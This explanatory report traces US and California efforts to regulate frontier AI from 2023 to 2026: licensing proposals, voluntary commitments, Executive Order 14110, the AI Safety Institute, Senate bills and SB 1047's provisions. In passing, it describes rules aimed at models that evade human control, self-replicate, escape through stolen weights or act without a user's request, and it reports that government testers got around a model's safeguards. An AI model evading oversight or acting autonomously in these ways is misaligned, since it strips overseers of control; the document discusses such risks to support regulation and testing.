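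A license also places the burden of proof on the developer. This mattered to Marcus because he distrusted the large companies' preferred plan, which he summed up as "Trust us." A wealthy company may treat a fine for a missing report as a business cost, but it cannot ignore losing permission to operate. Licensing also had supporters outside the industry. The executive director of CSET, a Georgetown University research center, told a House committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new organization to license AI software.

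These advantages depend on an agency that can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Evaluation methods were immature in 2023, and Blumenthal expected the companies' scientists to outmatch the government's. An agency without that skill might approve everything and falsely reassure the public, or it might delay useful products needlessly. A reporting duty demands less of the government and collects the information that a later licensing agency would need. It was the more sensible first step for anyone who thought there was time to build that expertise, but someone who expected a dangerous model within a year or two had better reason to want licensing immediately.

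### The charge of regulatory capture

Hawley feared *regulatory capture* in its usual sense, where an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. Marcus favored licensing but warned of a related danger, that Congress might "keep out the little players" with requirements only large companies could meet, without making anything safer. OpenAI had the most to gain from this because it was already in the lead. The suspicion lasted, and Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had faced criticism that their support for regulation could make it harder for smaller competitors to keep up.

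Altman replied that a capability threshold would exempt small firms. "The regulatory pressure should be on us," he told Welch, and on Google and the few other leading companies. He wanted to leave room for startups, open-source developers and independent researchers, though he thought they would still need to follow some rules because a small model can also do great harm. Booker asked whether it was dangerous for so few companies to control the most advanced models. Altman saw benefits as well as danger, since the government would have fewer companies to watch.

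The exemption works well for startups that train small models or build products on someone else's model. A company that can pay for a frontier training run can probably also pay for an audit. But for a challenger about to cross the threshold, a delay of several months could do more harm than any fee. Altman also said that a compute threshold might have to come down as algorithms became more efficient, which would bring smaller firms under the rules over time.

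Other licensing plans offered small firms less protection. Marcus wanted outside review of tools like Auto-GPT, an open-source program that outsiders built soon after OpenAI released its ChatGPT plugins. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework set no minimum size for a company selling facial recognition. It responded to Hawley's own objection with strict conflict-of-interest rules for the agency's staff. The right to sue would remain as a further safeguard if the agency became too friendly with the industry.

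### What became of the proposal

Inside Privacy reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill ready by the end of 2023. Congress never voted on the plan. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists it as neither enacted nor finalized. The White House instead relied on voluntary commitments and then on reporting requirements. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which did not require a license.

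Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, to testify before the Commerce Committee, which Republicans now controlled. Its chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, asked how harmful it would be to follow Europe with a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process." Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Smith, whose company had also proposed licenses in 2023, warned that pre-approval requirements would slow innovation. When Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was sufficient, Altman said no. He thought "some policy is good," but he had become more afraid of it going too far. Schatz did not think any Democrats were proposing European-style approval either.

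Cruz's wording encouraged Altman to say no. Altman could have rejected a European system while still favoring licenses for a handful of models, but he did not make that distinction. Requiring a license that an agency can refuse is a form of prior approval, so his answer contradicted the plan he had given Kennedy two years earlier.

Altman attributed the change to having "learned more about how the world works." In a comment reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. Axios' *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025) described a dramatic shift in favor of little or no regulation. The reversal also counts somewhat against the simplest version of the capture argument. If OpenAI had wanted licenses mainly to hold off competitors, it would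 still have had that motive in 2025, though much less hope of getting licenses.

In June 2026 Altman was urging lawmakers to reject a requirement for approval before release and to fund testing by the Commerce Department instead (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*). By then the Trump administration was gaining some of the influence a licensing agency would have, without a licensing law. Under pressure from officials, OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners. It released them widely in July after what it described as a green light from the government, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). Anthropic briefly had to disable two of its models after the Commerce Department imposed export controls.

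The administration also developed a voluntary framework that could give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Axios reported that the White House does not plan to publish the framework. Altman said the review of OpenAI's Astra model was voluntary, but "we of course did it." A licensing law would have had drawbacks too, but it could have set public standards and given companies a formal decision to challenge in court.

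OpenAI moved back toward compulsory rules that September, when it asked Congress for national requirements based on capability, including independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). One of its top executives also endorsed a plan for mandatory outside safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. These gates resemble the tests in Altman's 2023 plan, but they would amount to government approval only if an agency, rather than the company or its auditor, decided whether a model had passed.

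## The Biden administration and Senate leaders: voluntary testing and reporting first

In May 2023, the month Altman asked senators to adopt licensing, President Biden and Vice President Harris brought him and the heads of Google, Anthropic and Microsoft to the White House. The administration collected promises from the companies instead of taking up licensing, then required developers of the largest models to report on their work and set up a federal institute to learn how to test models. It expected binding safety standards to follow, mostly from Congress. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, also wanted legislation but thought senators had to understand the technology first.

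### Why testing and reporting came first

A law requiring developers to pass a safety test depends on a good test, and in 2023 evaluators were still improvising their methods. If Congress had written those methods into law, companies might have spent years passing tests that missed the real dangers. The government also had few people who could judge a company's results, and it could train more only by having them examine advanced models, which the companies held. Meanwhile, reports on large training runs would give officials some warning, and Biden could require those reports under existing law.

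The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) described the companies' voluntary promises as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations." Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, agreed in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the promises were valuable but had to lead to binding rules. Schumer told reporters in September 2023 that he expected some "rogue companies" to ignore any promises and drag the others down to "the lowest common denominator."

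The plan was weakest at its last step, because nothing in it obliged Congress to act once the tests were ready. A new president could also undo the earlier steps in a day.

### The July 2023 commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments on July 21, 2023. The most important was red-teaming, in which their own staff and outside experts would try to make new models misbehave before release. The tests were to cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking, the control of physical systems, self-replication, and bias. The companies also promised to share information about risks, guard unreleased model weights (the parameters) against theft, reward outsiders who found flaws, and publish reports on what their models could and could not do. The other commitments covered labels for AI-generated images and sound, research on social harms, and the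 use of AI against problems such as cancer and climate change.

The July commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4. A company somewhat behind OpenAI could therefore have released its best model untested without breaking its commitments. Eight more companies joined in September, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the scope for this group changed to models more powerful than the company's own best.

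Apple signed the voluntary commitments in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

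A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company might keep quiet about its defenses for good security reasons, some signatories hardly develop models, and Apple had had only five months to act on its promises. But the low scores also reflect a defect in the arrangement, because the White House created no way to monitor the promises and asked for public reports on only some of them. Even for the high scorers, Wang and colleagues could not tell whether a company had changed its behavior or was already doing what it promised.

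### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the 36-page *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on October 30, 2023. It covers civil rights, workers, privacy and much else. Section 4.2 sets the rules for frontier models under the Defense Production Act, the Korean War-era law that Jason Matheny of RAND had suggested using when he spoke to senators in April.

The order applied to "dual-use foundation models," meaning general models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform, or that someone could easily modify to perform, at a high level on tasks that seriously threaten security. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control. A model still counted if its developer had added safeguards. Because nobody could apply this definition mechanically, Biden set interim thresholds that the Commerce Department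 could later change:

- **General models:** more than 10²⁶ operations in training.
- **Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA:** more than 10²³ operations, a thousand times less.
- **Computing clusters:** a top speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second in one data center, with fast connections between the machines.

A cluster at that threshold, running at 40 percent of its top speed, would complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. It would need about 320,000 A100 chips, assuming Heim and Koessler's figure for the speed of each chip. The 25,000-chip cluster in their example, which runs for a year, would have fallen well below the threshold, but the developer would still have had to report the training run.

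Developers had to report any ongoing or planned training of such models and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights, how the weights were secured, and the results of red-team tests based on guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, was to write. Until that guidance existed, they had to report any tests they had conducted on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication, and what they had done about the results. Owners of large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

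The order set no score that a model had to reach and gave no official the power to stop a release. It did begin to set up a testing system by giving NIST 270 days to write guidelines and the Department of Energy the same time to plan tools for detecting nuclear, biological and chemical threats. It also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

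In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it did not finish the rule before Biden left office. No model known to exceed the main threshold had yet been released, so in practice the duty to report applied to plans and unfinished training runs. This was useful to a government that wanted early warning, and it makes it hard to argue that the reports slowed any product then on sale.

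### The AI Safety Institute

After Biden signed the order, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST to develop tests and guidelines. The institute had no power to regulate, and it needed access to the companies' models to do its work.

On August 29, 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart and suggest safety improvements to the two companies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, called the agreements "just the start." They were not legally binding, Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, and Google, Meta and xAI had not signed one.

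The two institutes published their first joint results that November, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In most cases, the American testers got around the safeguards they examined. They had tested the model before its release, but the findings became public about four weeks after it. Supporters of testing first could reasonably be pleased that government staff had examined a frontier model and learned something specific about it. But Anthropic alone decided whether to release the model, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for publishing test results.

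### Schumer's forums

Schumer set out his SAFE Innovation framework in a speech on June 21, 2023. SAFE stood for security, accountability, protecting the country's foundations (chiefly democracy and elections) and explainability. He called innovation the framework's "north star." He thought the most important and difficult part might be explainability, the ability to find out why a system gave a particular answer. He also said companies might not add safeguards if "their competitors won't be forced to do so."

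The framework listed subjects and questions but set no rules for developers. In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, Schumer argued that ordinary hearings, with five minutes of questions per senator, were too slow for AI. He would instead bring experts together for "AI Insight Forums" and do "years of work in a matter of months." He ran the forums with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana.

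More than 60 senators came to the first forum, on September 13. Each guest had three minutes to speak. Schumer called for a show of hands on whether AI needed any government regulation, and by his account everyone in the room agreed that it did. Raising a hand committed nobody to a particular rule, and the executives had quite different things in mind:

- **Elon Musk** wanted "a referee" and, according to Axios' *Musk, other tech giants agree legislation needed to regulate AI* (2023), a federal department of AI. He put the chance that AI "will kill us all" above zero.
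- **Eric Schmidt**, Google's former chief executive, also raised the danger to humanity's survival.
- **Mark Zuckerberg** of Meta spoke for open models. Zuckerberg (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum*, argued that American companies working with their government should set the world's standard. He added that Meta would reconsider if systems came close to superintelligence.
- **Arvind Krishna** of IBM opposed licenses.
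- **Sundar Pichai** of Google told reporters that government had a role in both innovation and safeguards, but gave no specifics.
- **Bill Gates**, Microsoft's co-founder, talked about feeding the hungry.

Civil rights and labor groups also took part. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher and the only academic invited, tried to draw attention to harms already happening, according to *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023).

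The public and press could not attend. Hawley refused to go to what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech." Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that senators had to sit and "ask no questions." Schumer replied that the subject was highly technical and that Congress needed experts, as it had for the 2022 law subsidizing semiconductor factories, according to *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy* (Confino, 2023). Privacy may have made the guests more candid, but it also left voters without a transcript, like the one of Altman's testimony in May, that they could use to hold the executives to what they said.

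### The roadmap of May 2024

After nine forums, the four senators of the Senate AI Working Group published their conclusions on May 15, 2024, in a 31-page roadmap rather than a bill. They asked for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI outside defense, a figure they took from a national commission that Schmidt had chaired. On most other subjects, they encouraged the Senate's committees to consider legislation. On frontier models, they returned to much the same question the forums had begun with eight months earlier, asking the committees to work out what circumstances would justify requiring an evaluation before release.

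Krishna praised the roadmap, while civil society groups mostly condemned it. Maya Wiley, who led the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, told Roll Call (2024) that it was "scant on details, especially the guardrails needed to prevent and mitigate harm." EPIC (2024), a privacy organization, released a "shadow report" with 52 other organizations and advocates, who argued that AI policy had already moved far beyond Schumer's starting point. Many of these critics cared more about discrimination and workers than about catastrophic risk, but people worried about catastrophe also complained that the senators had put off the decision.

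Schumer called the roadmap "balanced" between innovation and safety. SiliconANGLE's *Bipartisan Senate group proposes $32B in annual federal funding for AI innovation* (2024) quotes him and his colleagues as saying they had meant to "complement the traditional congressional committee-driven policy process." He had said in June 2023 that committees would write the laws, and any law needed Republican votes. This is a fair defense of the document, but it defends the timetable less well, because Congress had less than eight months left, including an election. Mintz already considered a comprehensive law unlikely in *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda Calling for $32 Billion* (2024).

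### What the Senate bills would have required

Apart from the Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework, senators made three main proposals on testing, which differed greatly in what they would have required of developers.

| Proposal | What it would have made mandatory | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework, April 2024 | Notice of frontier model development, security measures, and a license before release, based on safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats | An outline; a related bill in December 2024 died without a vote |
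| Thune–Klobuchar bill, November 2023 | Reports on AI used in important decisions such as hiring and lending; risk assessments and self-certification for the most critical uses | Approved by the Commerce Committee in July 2024; no floor vote |
| Future of AI Innovation Act, April 2024 | No testing by developers; a permanent AI Safety Institute and voluntary standards | Approved by the Commerce Committee in July 2024; no floor vote |

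The framework came from two Republican senators, Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas; a Democrat, Jack Reed of Rhode Island; and Angus King of Maine, an independent who caucused with the Democrats. It used the same 10²⁶ threshold as Biden's order but, unlike the order, would have let the government block a model's release. It did not require a new agency and listed the Commerce and Energy Departments as alternatives.

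John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, based their bill mainly on how people used AI, as IBM had recommended in 2023. Even a company that trained the world's most powerful model would have avoided the bill's strictest rules unless someone used the model for something on the critical list. The Future of AI Innovation Act, from Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Todd Young, fitted the administration's approach best. It would have written the institute into law so that a later president could not simply abolish it. AGORA's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) lists the bill as defunct. Schumer, who had the most control over the floor as majority leader, brought neither committee-approved bill to a vote.

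### The letter to OpenAI

On July 22, 2024, with no law requiring safety testing, Senators Brian Schatz, Peter Welch, Mark Warner, Angus King and Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety promises. Employees had complained of rushed testing and of agreements that stopped them from criticizing the company. The senators asked whether OpenAI would let government agencies test its next major model before release, and whether it would keep a 2023 promise to devote a fifth of its computing power to safety research.

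Altman answered publicly within two weeks. He wrote that OpenAI was arranging early access for the AI Safety Institute and had dropped the restrictions on former employees. He also repeated the promise of a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, but broadened it to cover "safety efforts across the entire company." In 2023 OpenAI had promised that computing power specifically for controlling AI much smarter than people, and it had disbanded the team responsible in May 2024. The letter probably helped bring about the testing agreement that NIST announced in August.

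### Republican objections and the revocation

Republicans disagreed about binding rules, as the sponsors of these bills show. Young told reporters at the first forum that he wanted Congress to act, but not "more boldly or over-broadly than the circumstances require." Republican opposition to Biden's order was much broader. In March 2024 Nancy Mace of South Carolina held a House subcommittee hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI."

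The legal objection was that Biden had stretched a law about production into a power to regulate software. The Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank at George Mason University, argued that earlier presidents had used the Defense Production Act for tangible problems of supply and production. The Commerce Department relied on a part of the act that lets the government collect information from industry and had long been used for surveys. A continuing duty to report planned products and safety tests goes further than a survey, but not nearly as far as ordering a company to change its product. No court settled whether the act authorized the reporting requirement.

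In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order, which they said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. They said they would support development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead. The "Leftwing ideas" were presumably the passages on equity and discrimination, which make up a good part of the order. Section 4.2, which required the reports, deals with weapons, hacking, influence and self-replication. Trump could have dropped the civil rights passages and kept the reports, but he revoked the whole order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

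The companies' 2023 promises survived because they were separate from the order. The companies had said they would keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force. The institute also survived at first, since the Commerce Department had created it and the order did not mention it. Kelly left in February 2025. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security."

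The center kept testing models but focused more on security and less on the broader concerns of Biden's order. By June 2026 it had review agreements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, up from two companies in 2024. Participation was still voluntary.

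## California's SB 1047 and the case for mandatory testing

In September 2023, Scott Wiener introduced a short outline of a state law on AI safety, and on February 7, 2024, he introduced SB 1047. Three advocacy groups, the Center for AI Safety, Encode Justice and Economic Security California, sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped develop it and argued for it. An early analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), describes the bill's purpose as making developers put "appropriate safeguards and policies into place to prevent critical harms."

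The bill would have required developers of very large models to plan for catastrophe before training, test the model before using or releasing it, and hold it back if the remaining risk was unreasonable. Developers would not have needed a permit, but the state could have sued them for failing to meet these requirements.

Legislators amended the bill ten times before Newsom vetoed it. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), sets out a developer's duties in roughly the order the developer would meet them.

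### Which models the bill covered

A covered model had to be trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure in Biden's executive order, and that computation had to cost more than $100 million. The developer would estimate the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, excluding salaries and data.

At first the compute threshold would have mattered more. With Heim and Koessler's figures for the A100 chip, 10²⁶ operations take about 220 million chip-hours at 40 percent of top speed. Such a run costs more than $100 million if a chip-hour costs more than about 45 cents, and cloud companies charged well above that in 2024. The dollar threshold would have mattered later, as computing became cheaper and smaller companies could afford such runs. It would have spared those companies the expense of complying, even though a lower training cost does not make a model less dangerous.

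A company could also become a developer by fine-tuning someone else's covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used fewer operations than that to train GPT-4. Summaries of the bill often gave only the dollar figure, which made the rule sound much broader than it was.

From January 2027, California's Government Operations Agency was to update both compute thresholds every year, but it could not change the dollar amounts, which would rise only with inflation. The agency therefore could not have extended the law to a model that cost $60 million to train, even if it considered the model dangerous.

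### What counted as a critical harm

The duties concerned *critical harms*, which a model had to cause or "materially enable." The bill listed four kinds:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
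- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The third item addressed the loss of human control that had worried the signers of the pause letter. The fourth left courts some discretion, and the bill did not define "mass casualties."

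Legislators also excluded some harms. A developer would not have been responsible for information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, such as the contents of a chemistry textbook. It also would not have been responsible when someone combined the model with other software, if the model had not materially contributed to the danger. These exclusions resemble the test Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023, which is based on how much access to a model adds to the risk.

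### Before training

Before starting to train a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers such as foreign intelligence services. It also had to be able to shut the model down promptly.

A full shutdown meant stopping training, the model itself and every derivative, but only where the developer controlled them. A company that had published its model's weights did not have to shut down copies on other people's computers. Before a shutdown, the developer had to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure, since a hospital or power company could by then depend on the model.

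The main document was the *safety and security protocol*, in which the developer had to explain how it would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown. The requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. A senior employee would be responsible for compliance. The developer had to publish the protocol but could remove trade secrets and anything that endangered public safety. The attorney general could ask for the full version.

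The protocol had to describe how the tests accounted for later changes to the version the developer intended to sell, including fine-tuning, added tools and the removal of safeguards. This was a heavier burden for open-weight developers, who cannot control such changes.

Writing the plan before training is difficult because nobody knows yet what the model will be able to do. The bill partly addressed this by requiring an annual review. The early deadline still had a purpose, because a company that has already spent $100 million on a model has a strong motive to write a plan that the model will pass.

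### Before and after release

After training a model, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, take reasonable care to add safeguards, and try to ensure that the model's actions could be traced back to it. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model.

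The developer also had to meet these duties before using the model for anything besides training, evaluation or legal compliance, so it could not avoid them by keeping the model private and using it for work on its own products.

A chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the statement of compliance and send it to the attorney general within 30 days after the model's first use or release, and then once a year. The statement had to describe the critical harms the model might enable, the chance that the protocol would fail to prevent them, and how the officer had checked that the company was complying. The timing is one of the clearest differences from licensing, because the model could be in public use for a month before the state received the statement.

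Several duties continued for as long as the model was in use:

- **Audits.** From January 1, 2026, the developer had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report. The auditor would check compliance with the law, including the company's internal controls.
- **Incident reports.** The developer had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Incidents included the theft or escape of model weights, the failure of important controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request.
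- **Whistleblower protection.** A developer could not punish or silence employees who told the state that it was breaking the safety rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The bill's whistleblower protection would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. It would also have covered warnings about models below the thresholds, and applied even if the employer had broken no law. Covered developers could not have used agreements like those OpenAI employees had complained about to stop reports to the state. They would also have had to set up an anonymous channel for complaints and give monthly updates to anyone who used it.

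The bill also required cloud companies that operated large computing clusters to keep records on any customer renting enough computing power to train a covered model. They had to record who the customer was, how it was paying and whether it meant to train such a model, and they had to be able to shut down its work. The bill also planned a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, CalCompute, which depended on legislators later funding it.

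### Enforcement

The bill let the attorney general sue a developer for violations, but civil penalties applied only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. If the compute cost $150 million, those maximums would be $15 million and $45 million. The state could also seek damages, including punitive damages.

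An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, had no such condition. The attorney general could have asked a judge to halt a release because the developer had skipped its tests, even if nobody had been hurt and no harm was imminent. The final text therefore still allowed enforcement before any harm, but the company would have faced an order and legal costs instead of a fine. For a wealthy developer with a product ready to sell, a delay might have been a more serious threat than a fine.

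Under the bill, a court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have considered the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, how rigorously it had investigated the risks, and how the protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. None of these factors was conclusive. Because of the comparison, one careful company could have raised the standard for its competitors, but a careless developer would have looked better if the whole industry was careless too.

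### The amendments of August 2024

On August 15, the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill on condition that it change substantially. The new text appeared on August 19, and legislators amended it again on August 22. Wiener made several of the changes at Anthropic's request.

| Subject | Text before August 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of care | "Reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | "Reasonable care" to avoid such a risk |
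| Statements to the state | Certification under penalty of perjury, a crime | Signed statement of compliance; no criminal penalty |
| State oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | No division; the attorney general receives statements, and an existing agency writes rules that a nine-member board must approve |
| Penalties before harm | Civil penalties possible for a violation alone | Civil penalties only after harm or an imminent threat; injunctions possible earlier |
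| Fine-tuned models | A compute threshold without a minimum cost | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million |
| Shutdown of copies outside the developer's control | Wiener had already narrowed this duty in June, after open-source developers objected | Not required |

The change in the standard of care, from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care," drew the most attention. Critics thought "reasonable assurance" sounded like a demand that developers guarantee nobody could ever misuse a model. Reasonable care is the standard in negligence law, and courts have long applied it to new products. Supporters argued that it did not require certainty and that AI developers already owed this duty to the public.

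Under ordinary negligence law, an injured person sues after the event and has to find out what the company knew. If developers already owed a duty of reasonable care, the main changes under SB 1047 would have been that they had to write down their precautions in advance and keep their test results, and that the state could act before anyone was injured.

Dropping the Frontier Model Division probably weakened the bill more in practice than the change of wording did. The California Senate Judiciary Committee had described a state body to oversee the development of powerful models as a central part of the March version. Without the division, no new office of specialists would have read the companies' statements, so the attorney general's lawyers would have had to recognize inadequate tests themselves. The Government Operations Agency would still have written binding rules for auditors and guidance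 on preventing critical harms, and the Board of Frontier Models would have included experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety.

Because of the amendments, the accuracy of a criticism can depend on which version of the bill it addressed. The warning that engineers might go to prison over a false safety certificate had some basis in the July text, but the amendments removed that basis before the bill reached Newsom.

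### Three cases under the final text

Suppose that a large developer spends $150 million on computation for a new model and uses 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The model passes both thresholds, so every duty described above applies. The developer writes and publishes its protocol before training. Later tests show that the model can give a biology student substantial help, unavailable to the student elsewhere, in making a dangerous virus.

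The developer may still sell access over the internet if its safeguards reduce the risk to a reasonable level. Publishing the weights would be harder to justify, because users could remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. If the developer publishes them anyway, the attorney general can ask a court to stop it. If a violation leads to an attack, the state can seek damages and a penalty of up to $15 million.

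In the second case, a firm spends $12 million on fine-tuning that model. It has passed the $10 million threshold and may assume that the law covers it. At the price per operation that the first developer paid, however, $12 million buys 8 percent of the original computation:

0.08 × 1.2 × 10²⁶ = 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations

This is less than a third of the 3 × 10²⁵ needed, so the firm's version is a *covered model derivative* and the firm does not take on a developer's duties. Before releasing its model, the original developer must consider what such a firm might do with it. If the original model had used at least 3.75 × 10²⁶ operations for its $150 million, the firm's $12 million would reach the threshold at the same price per operation. The firm would then become a developer and need its own protocol, tests and audits.

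In the third case, a startup spends $2 million either training a small model from scratch or fine-tuning the large one. Either way, its spending is far below the dollar thresholds, so it doesn't need a protocol or an auditor and doesn't have to submit a statement of compliance to the state.

The definition of a derivative includes fine-tuned copies below the compute threshold only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, it excludes the startup's $2 million version, which is not a covered model either. This was probably a drafting error. The original developer would still have had to consider cheap fine-tuning, because the protocol had to address modifications of every kind. The law might also have affected the startup indirectly, if the first developer decided not to publish its weights.

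### Wiener's argument

Senator Scott Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. He also described it as a "light touch" in his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

This is a strong argument for the testing requirements, because the companies had already committed in July 2023 to testing, protecting unreleased weights and publishing reports. The requirements would have placed little extra burden on companies that meant to keep their promises, while stopping others from gaining an advantage by breaking them. Wang and colleagues later gave the companies low scores based on public evidence, which suggests that Wiener was right not to rely on promises.

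The argument works less well for the rest of the bill. In July 2023 the companies had not agreed to annual outside audits, a shutdown requirement, lawsuits by the state, or letting a court decide whether a remaining risk was reasonable. A company could sincerely support testing and still object to these provisions, so opposing SB 1047 did not by itself prove that a company had been insincere in 2023.

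Wiener's second argument was that Congress had not acted. He said he would welcome a strong federal law that overrode his own, but he expected an "uphill fight" to get one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). In the meantime, he wanted California to lead. Consistent with this position, under the final text the chapter would not apply where federal law preempted it. His forecast was accurate. More than two years later, Congress still had not passed a law requiring safety tests for frontier models.

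He also denied that the state had to choose between safety and a successful industry. "Innovation and safety can go hand in hand," he said in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office. The bill's narrow scope supported his view. It was one of roughly 50 AI bills before the legislature, the Los Angeles Times reported, and most AI companies would never have trained a model large enough for the bill to affect them.

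### Scientists, employees and Musk

Support from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio gave the bill much of its scientific authority. In August 2024 they joined Stuart Russell and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, in writing to California's leaders that the bill was the bare minimum for effective regulation. They added that the state regulated sandwich shops more closely than AI systems that might cause a catastrophe.

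Hinton thought the bill struck a sensible balance. He remained enthusiastic about AI in medicine but wanted a law with strong enforcement, and he thought California was the natural place to start because the industry had grown up there. Bengio objected to letting companies judge the safety of their own AI systems, which governments do not accept from the makers of medicines or aircraft.

The comparison with medicines makes the bill look somewhat stricter than it was, because developers would still have designed and graded their own tests. Outside auditors would have checked that a developer followed the law, and a court might eventually have disagreed with the developer's judgment. Bengio's objection, taken strictly, is an argument for licensing. SB 1047 stopped short of that, which is why he and his co-signers could describe it as a minimum.

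Lessig was representing former OpenAI employees without charge when he wrote in support of the bill. He considered the bill very modest and compared its shutdown requirement to a circuit breaker. Two of those former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, also supported it. They had left OpenAI after losing confidence that it would develop advanced AI responsibly, and the company's opposition to the bill disappointed them.

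On September 9, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Newsom to sign the bill. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain and help people attack critical infrastructure. They considered it feasible and appropriate for companies to test for such dangers and adopt reasonable safeguards.

The letter is useful evidence on feasibility because some signers had worked with the tests directly and many were contradicting their own employers. It is weaker evidence of opinion inside the companies, which employed many thousands of others who did not sign. The signers also had a direct interest in the whistleblower protections, though this is hard to fault, since someone who expects to report a danger has good reason to want protection.

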